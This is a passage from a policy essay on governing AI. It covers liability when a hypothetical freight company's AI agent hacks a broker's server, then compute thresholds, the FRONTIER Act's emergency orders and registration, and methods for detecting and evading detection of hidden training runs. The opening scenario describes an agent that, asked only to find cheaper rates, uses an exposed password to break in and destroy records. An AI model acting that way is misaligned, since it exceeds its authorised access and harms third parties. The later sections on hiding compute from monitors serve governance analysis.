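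Senator Hawley would hold both liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he takes no position on whether AI threatens humanity, but argues that companies cannot describe their products as out of control and also avoid responsibility for the damage.

### One accident under American law

Suppose a freight company in Ohio, with $20 million in assets, asks an AI agent to find cheaper rates. The agent comes across an exposed password, enters a broker's server and wrecks its booking records, causing $10 million in damage.

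Courts treat a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so the freight company can't escape liability by blaming the software. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

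The broker's most obvious claim is negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the broker would generally have to prove that the freight company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused it an injury the law recognises. If the company had restricted the agent's access and watched its activity as carefully as could reasonably be expected, the broker would lose. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if it had been careful. The broker's lawyers would have less to prove, and a court would not need to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

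Product liability applies mainly to a product's maker. The broker might argue that the model was defective because it hacked to complete a routine task. American courts have begun to let such claims proceed. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida federal court in 2025 allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products.

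Criminal law fits the case worst. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets anyone who has lost at least $5,000 sue, but it generally requires that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Nobody at the freight company intended such access, and perhaps nobody there knew about it.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply provisions of the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators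 or developers. The bill's reach over operators depends on whose recklessness counts. Software has no state of mind in law, so a court would presumably consider whether the freight company was reckless, and a company that had taken sensible precautions might still escape liability.

The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The broker is such a third party, since it never bought anything from the developer or agreed to its terms. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills as creating grounds to sue operators as well as developers over hacking, and calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

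Liability law can also restrict training. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright reports that the attorney general wants a court to forbid the company to develop new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the court agrees, a state court will have used consumer protection law to impose something like a licence for training.

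### Duties and compensation in Europe

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 26 will impose duties that apply before any accident happens. It will cover deployers who use AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them. An inspector can check most of this by visiting an office and asking for documents. However, a freight agent probably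 wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 26 would not have helped the broker.

The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation after a defective product harms them. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers are liable and, in some cases, so are importers and distributors. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

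Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption suits hobbyists, but it is less clear how it applies to a large company that publishes a model's weights for free while hoping to profit in other ways.

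Only natural persons can receive compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A European broker whose booking records were wrecked could not claim under it and would have to rely on national law.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1968 how the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it together deter an offender. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and others later applied the idea to accidents. If a company that causes harm H has to pay only with probability p, it must pay H/p for its expected payment to equal the harm. If the courts catch one in five companies that each cause $10 million of harm, each one they catch should pay $50 million.

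Suppose the freight company could buy monitoring software for $3 million that lowered the chance of the accident from 50% to 10%. The software prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the company pays only $10 million when it is caught, the software saves it 40% × 20% × $10 million, or $800,000, so the company won't buy it. A penalty of $50 million would raise the saving to $4 million, and the company would then buy the software.

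Ordinary damages cover only the victim's loss, so any extra amount needed to make up for offenders who escape liability has to come from fines or punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A defendant would rarely pay more than about ten times the harm, including compensation, which is enough only if at least one offender in ten is held liable. The EU's maximum fine for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A company with a turnover of €500 million would face a maximum of €15 million. If it had a one in five chance of being fined, that fine alone would fully deter only harms of up to €3 million.

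### When the defendant cannot pay

The freight company has only $20 million to lose, so it treats a $50 million penalty as a $20 million one. The software would then save it $1.6 million but cost $3 million, so it goes without the software and takes the risk. The software would be worth buying only if the company had at least about $37 million in assets. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Companies can make it worse deliberately, for example by running their riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

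Even the largest companies could not pay for the harm caused by a catastrophe. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause over $13 trillion of harm, more than any company is worth. Even if courts were certain to hold it liable, a company worth $1 trillion would stand to lose less than 8% of that amount.

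Prison can deter people who have no money left to lose, which is one reason Murphy wants executives to face it. But prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind, and the panellists Keith reports on warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Prison is also not much of a threat to a user who means to commit mass murder and doesn't expect to survive.

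A state could require deployers to carry insurance, as most states require drivers to. If the freight company had to hold $50 million of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $5 million without the monitoring software and $1 million with it. If the insurer could check whether the software was running, it would lower the premium by about $4 million, and the company would buy the software. If it couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would have even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Some US states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. In those states the policy couldn't cover the multiplier, so the software would lower the premium by only $800,000.

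Keith's panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, as a model. Each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that level. A similar scheme for AI would pay for many serious accidents, but $16 billion is about a tenth of one per cent of the damage in the pandemic example.

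Sharing liability with the developer is more promising for accidents of moderate size. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which must then recover the other parties' shares. If the broker could collect from a rich developer, the developer would pay whatever the freight company couldn't. The developer would then have good reason to build the monitoring into its agent, or to refuse customers who used it carelessly. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose joint and several liability where both developer and deployer contributed to the harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act treats the deployer more as a fallback, since a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, according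 to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

Developers can undo much of this by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of agents now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If such a term also lets the developer recover what it has paid from the freight company, the cost returns to the party least able to bear it. The Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026 that address this differently. Its product liability bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, and let courts divide the cost according to each party's contribution to the harm. Its strict liability bill would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm that their models cause, without requiring victims to prove a defect, and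 would exempt deployers and users. A developer that released its weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

At this point the law again targets the developer, which is what LeCun warned against. A developer that must pay for its customers' accidents has to think about them during training. Unlike a ban, liability lets the developer decide how to prevent them. But in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Sacks's critics object that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

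In 1984 Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The first and last grounds favour liability for a freight company that uses AI, because the company knows its own business better than any regulator and a court costs little until something goes wrong. The other two favour regulation when the possible harm is enormous or hard to trace. Shavell thought it was often best to use both. A state that followed him might rely on liability for the freight company, perhaps with compulsory insurance, and set rules in advance only for the few developers whose models could do more damage than anyone could pay for.

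## The case for compute thresholds and registration

A government that wants advance rules only for the developers who could do the most damage has to identify them, preferably before their models exist. The usual proposal is to identify them by training compute. Developers who use more than a set amount of compute to train a model would have to tell an authority, test the model and report what goes wrong. They could still train models of any size, whereas a ban such as MIRI's treaty would prohibit training above the threshold.

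### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, but they think nothing else is available so early. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model produces an output, and about four more when the computer works out the corrections to the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that American laws use.

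A cloud provider that has never seen the model can get a similar figure from the hardware. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16,000 of them would need around ten weeks. A customer who rented that many chips for that long and declared only a small training run would have some explaining to do. (It might answer that it had mostly been running inference, which the rental bill alone could not disprove.)

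Training compute also helps predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers have derived scaling laws from many training runs, which show that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute rises. Models with fewer errors are usually more capable. This discourages evasion, because a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

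Heim and Koessler want to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the authority and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They would also accept some precautions based on compute alone, so long as the authority could lift them if they proved unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can.

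### What the filter lets through

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. She preferred thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which is to find models that deserve a closer look.

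Their reply addresses only the mistake of flagging a large model that turns out to be harmless. The tests will show that it is harmless, and its developer will have lost some time and money. But the filter can also miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous, and that model would never be tested. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that such models may exist and say that other laws partly cover them. The filter therefore works well if the worst dangers come from the largest models first, but nobody can be sure that they will.

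The EU's AI Act partly remedies this problem by allowing exceptions to its compute threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

The main American proposal is more rigid. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The official would have to consider algorithmic progress, which is odd, because Heim and Koessler give that as a reason to lower a threshold. They also give reasons to raise one, such as evidence that the models it covers are safe, or falling costs that bring ever smaller firms under it. When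 they wrote, the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, enough to go from the European threshold to the American one.

### Counting money instead of operations

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that pretraining compute reveals less about a model now that post-training and extra computation during inference improve models so much. They also argue that many of the risks depend on the company as a whole, such as how well it guards its weights or what it does with models it has not released. They suggest regulating companies whose spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

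Legislators have mostly added a financial threshold to the compute threshold instead of replacing it. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A Utah bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act replaces FLOP with a cost threshold, covering models whose training compute would have cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, Broadband Breakfast reports. A court can understand a price more easily than 10²⁶ operations, but $100 million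 buys more compute as chips improve.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending avoids imposing the same mandates on smaller innovators.

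Requiring both conditions leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue raises $3 billion from investors to train a very capable model. Without revenue it would not count as "large", so it would escape the audits and registration. Until it deployed the model, it would not have to publish a report on it, and would owe the authority only reports of critical incidents. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap. It is hard to see whom the condition protects, since a company with $1 billion to spend on AI can afford an auditor.

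Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover this laboratory if it spent the money quickly enough, but would miss a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for $50 million. Spending also shows up in accounts after the event, whereas a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. A law could cover developers that meet either the compute or the spending threshold, but the FRONTIER Act requires both. A company that stayed just below 10²⁶ operations on every model would therefore be exempt even if it spent $10 billion.

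### What the laws require

The laws and the bill below let developers train models of any size.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 |
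| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
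| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10²⁶ operations; further duties at two levels of revenue and spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, incident reports within 72 hours; outside assessment of the largest developers | Emergency order against development, deployment or internal use | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law; most duties a year after enactment |

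Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws among those the FRONTIER Act was meant to override. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft of the federal text adopted many of the states' safety provisions but changed the penalties and the definition of a critical incident.

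A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. California holds developers to what they have published, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would go further. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an outside auditor would check every year whether each large developer follows its own. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they behave as they do.

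The verifiers would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The developer would choose and pay them, which would give them a motive to be lenient, although they could lose their licence if a model they had passed proved unsafe. They would also apply an odd standard. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure most cancers could justify a substantial risk of catastrophe.

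A threshold can also trigger stricter duties. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to let the Department of Energy test their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### An emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would not cap training, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a particular training run. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for instance because the model helps to make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack on its own, or escapes its developer's control. Unlike the AI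 Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would cover models that a company has never offered to anyone.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

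The timetable is tight for the government too. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes sooner. If the developer applies on the tenth day and the Secretary takes all 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. If the department misses that deadline, it cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A department short of technical staff could easily lose an order this way, even if its worries were justified.

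To use the power, the Secretary has to know about the danger. Most of the evidence would come from the Act's other duties. Large developers would summarise the risks of their internal use every three months, all frontier developers would report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, and a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. So the order should work best against companies that already cooperate, and would do little about a developer that had never reported its training run.

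The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not enforce an improvised order, like the one under which Anthropic suspended access to a model in 2026, if it gave such a risk as the reason.

### The revision of November 2026

As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in its three main areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version, which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Ten days later her office had not published the full text, so it is too early to say whether the emergency power has changed.

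Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. They also report that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Without his support the bill would be harder to pass, because Trump would still have to sign it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November.

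Keeping the state laws would help enforcement, because California and New York could still sue under their own laws if a future Secretary of Commerce ignored the Act. But developers would have to satisfy several authorities at once, which the industry wanted a federal law to prevent.

### What a register reveals

With a register of developers, the authority knows whom to contact. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing its name, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. These details would help the Secretary serve an order quickly, but the filing would contain nothing about models or chips. A new developer would also have 90 days to file after it first qualified as large, which is long enough to complete a five-week training run.

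The EU registers models by requiring companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or of learning that they will. The Commission then knows that a large model exists, perhaps while it is still being trained, but it depends on companies to count their compute honestly and report it.

Biden's executive order also required owners to report large computing clusters. A register of clusters shows where a big training run could happen, even if nobody has declared one. It does not show what the machines are doing, but if a registered cluster has been busy for four months and nobody has declared a model, officials know which owner to ask about it.

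Registering individual chips would reveal stockpiles before anyone assembled them into a cluster, as well as clusters too small to report. It would require a record of every sale and resale of millions of chips, which is accurate only if someone checks that the chips are where their owners say they are. The authority also needs a register of cloud customers to cover developers who own no chips. The US has approached this mainly through export controls. Lau and her co-authors report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 because Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

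None of the laws in the table requires owners to register clusters or chips, or cloud providers to register their customers. The laws cover only models and developers, so they depend on developers to identify themselves.

### When someone modifies a model

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that changes a model somebody else trained takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify, and the rule does spare thousands of firms that adapt a model for their own customers. But it can miss dangerous changes, because fine-tuning takes little compute and can remove a model's safeguards as well as improve its skills.

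The FRONTIER Act adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, but it doesn't make clear whether this applies when different developers do the training and the fine-tuning. If it does, a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations has trained a frontier model and must publish a risk report before sharing it. If only a developer's own compute counts, almost nobody who modifies a model is covered. The Under Secretary would probably have to settle this, since the first reading is unenforceable and the second would let almost anyone remove safeguards without reporting it.

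For a developer's own models, the bill ties new reports to practical changes rather than to compute. If releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a new report first.

An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model it names, and to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. Otherwise a developer could adjust a few weights and claim to have a different model. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them. An unconnected person in another state who downloaded the weights a month earlier could keep using them.

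### Fines and enforcement so far

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. It would take in enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation in roughly ten minutes, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation in about half an hour. Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary violation that continued for a whole year would cost up to $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue, while failing to register for a year would cost $3.65 million. The EU could fine the same developer $1.5 billion.

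Defying an emergency order for a year would cost up to $3.65 billion, or about 7% of revenue, and a successful model might well earn enough to cover that. This is presumably why the bill adds court injunctions and up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an order. For the smallest company in the top tier, which earns about $1.7 billion a year, the maximum fine would be more than twice its revenue. The EU's percentage-based fines treat companies of different sizes more evenly, but the FRONTIER Act's daily fines give a company more reason to stop quickly.

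Governments have had little time to test these penalties. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed rules requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not completed them when Trump rescinded the order. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and New York's has not yet taken effect.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers under the AI Act and demand documents and information from them. It can also fine a company for a false answer. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and then require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act. An information request takes little effort to send, but the Commission can send one only to a company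 it already suspects of having trained a large model.

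## Whether a large training run can be found and checked

A developer that means to break a limit on training won't declare the run, so someone else has to find it. The difficulty depends mostly on how many chips the run needs. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or a kilowatt per chip.

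| Size of run | Where this limit appears | H100s for 100 days | Power | H100s for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, FRONTIER Act | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 290 | 0.3 MW | 79 | 0.08 MW |

A stricter limit can be breached by a smaller training run, which is harder to detect. A site that draws 29 MW uses as much electricity as a town, while one that draws 0.3 MW uses about as much as a large supermarket. An evader can make the site smaller still by training for longer, as the right-hand columns show. Newer chips also do more computation per watt than the H100, so these power figures are probably somewhat high.

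Fithian estimates that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which implies a power draw of at least 100 MW. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100, the run would have taken 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI probably used faster chips, so the true figure is probably higher.

### What shows from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, though they can't detect the computation itself. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but its row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers would look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An operator with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found at hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container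 with ordinary air conditioning.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that looks for data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better than one researcher with public images, so 10 MW is only a rough guide. If it is about right, satellites would reveal a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations but could miss the same run spread over a year. They could miss a run of 10²⁵ operations over either period.

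A great advantage of satellites is that a state can use them today without anyone's permission. But Clymer's result offers little evidence about finding sites that owners try to hide, for example by putting the chips underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s with full confidence, although it suggests the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Astra needed a site of about 100,000.

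Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which run at nearly the same load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run at a steady load, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. A regulator with these records would still have to visit many of these sites to learn which held AI chips. Ansari adds that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

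Electricity records would hardly help at the lower limits. The open-weight model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, more than half of MIRI's ceiling. Training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and millions of businesses use power on this scale. An evader can also generate its own electricity. Power monitoring can already be used for rough detection, but it needs the utility's cooperation, which a government can require only within its own country and can't expect from a rival.

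### Following the chips

Chip sales leave records, whatever the building that houses the chips looks like. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about 35 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 100 days, or 3,500 runs of 10²⁴. The missing chips probably belong to many different owners, but nobody can show that they do.

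It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has traced just 15% of the chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large ones.

Tax records could in principle expose much smaller breaches than satellites can. In Nautilus, Fithian gives the example of a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment and certainly reports it to the tax office. That would buy about 330 H100s at around $30,000 each, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in 100 days. Tax records work against companies, but much less well against a government that trains a model in secret, because the government can keep its purchases out of its tax files and its rival has no access to them.

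A registry that followed each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would stop the number of hidden chips from growing. Governments would then need to find existing chips only once, when an agreement began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Ansari classes trade data analysis as ready now, and a chip registry as needing engineering but no fundamental research.

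### Inspectors, informants and spies

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. In Scher and Thiergart's simplest version, they visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Six of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares also include challenge inspections, which let inspectors follow up a suspicion at short notice.

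The number of sites to inspect depends heavily on the limit. A 2023 estimate put the world's data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, and those above 0.1 MW at between 10,000 and 30,000. The first range is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. A few hundred inspectors could perhaps cover the larger sites, but MIRI's treaty would require them to cover most of the smaller ones too. Counting the chips at a site also wouldn't show how they had been used.

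Employees often know about a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective, because they have worked in other fields and can test many kinds of claim. A government could set up a whistle-blower programme quickly, but it would be weaker at small sites, which have few employees. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that someone would report it would be 63% for a project with 100 staff and about 10% for one with ten. A state could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

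In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. They take a similar view of spies and hackers, who can discover that a state has left a site out of its declaration but are unlikely to get reliable, continuing access to everything a rival computes. Intercepting network traffic is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the machines from the internet. Seismic sensors may pick up the vibration of cooling equipment underground, but somebody has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

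Governments would most like to know how likely these methods are, together, to expose a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't give a probability, because it depends on secret capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, purchase records and informants each had an even chance of revealing a site and failed independently. Together they would reveal it seven times out of eight. But a state that can put its chips under a mountain can probably also generate their power and staff the site with soldiers, so the methods would tend to fail together, making detection less likely.

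The speed of detection also matters. If a government has a 50% chance of finding a site within a year, and the chance is the same every day, it has only a 17% chance of finding it before a 100-day training run ends. But the owner first has to buy the chips and build the site, which may take longer than the training and gives the government more to notice.

### Telling training from inference

A developer could train a forbidden model in a publicly known data centre and claim that the chips were serving customers.

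Training and inference look different from outside the chip. In training, thousands of chips work on one model. Each processes its share of the data, then they exchange corrections to the weights and repeat, which produces heavy, regular traffic between them. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and demand usually rises and falls over the customers' day. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. Ansari reports that a program using such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it.

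When breaches are rare, a program with 95% accuracy raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that cloud companies run 10,000 large jobs a year, ten of them forbidden training runs, and that the program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs but also flag about 500 legal ones. Inspectors could investigate that many alarms, though doing so would cost some money and annoy customers.

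Evasion is a more serious difficulty. A developer could pause the exchange of corrections, mix training with real customer requests, or add pointless work to change the pattern of power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy for a classifier developed over five rounds of attempted evasion and improvement. That is encouraging, but a state with billions of dollars at stake would put more effort into evasion than two researchers could.

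The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Most of the chips may be running inference most of the time, even though the purpose is to change the weights. A classifier that looks for the pattern of pretraining could easily misclassify this work as running a model for customers.

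Developers who rent chips can also split a run into jobs that each look too small to report. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect this. Detection would be harder if the developer used several providers that didn't share their records, and cloud records wouldn't show the run at all if the developer owned the chips. In the United States, the Constitution could limit how far a government can look beyond billing data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees First and Fourth Amendment problems if a law compels access to encrypted user data or makes providers build the means to decrypt it.

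### Accounting for every chip-hour

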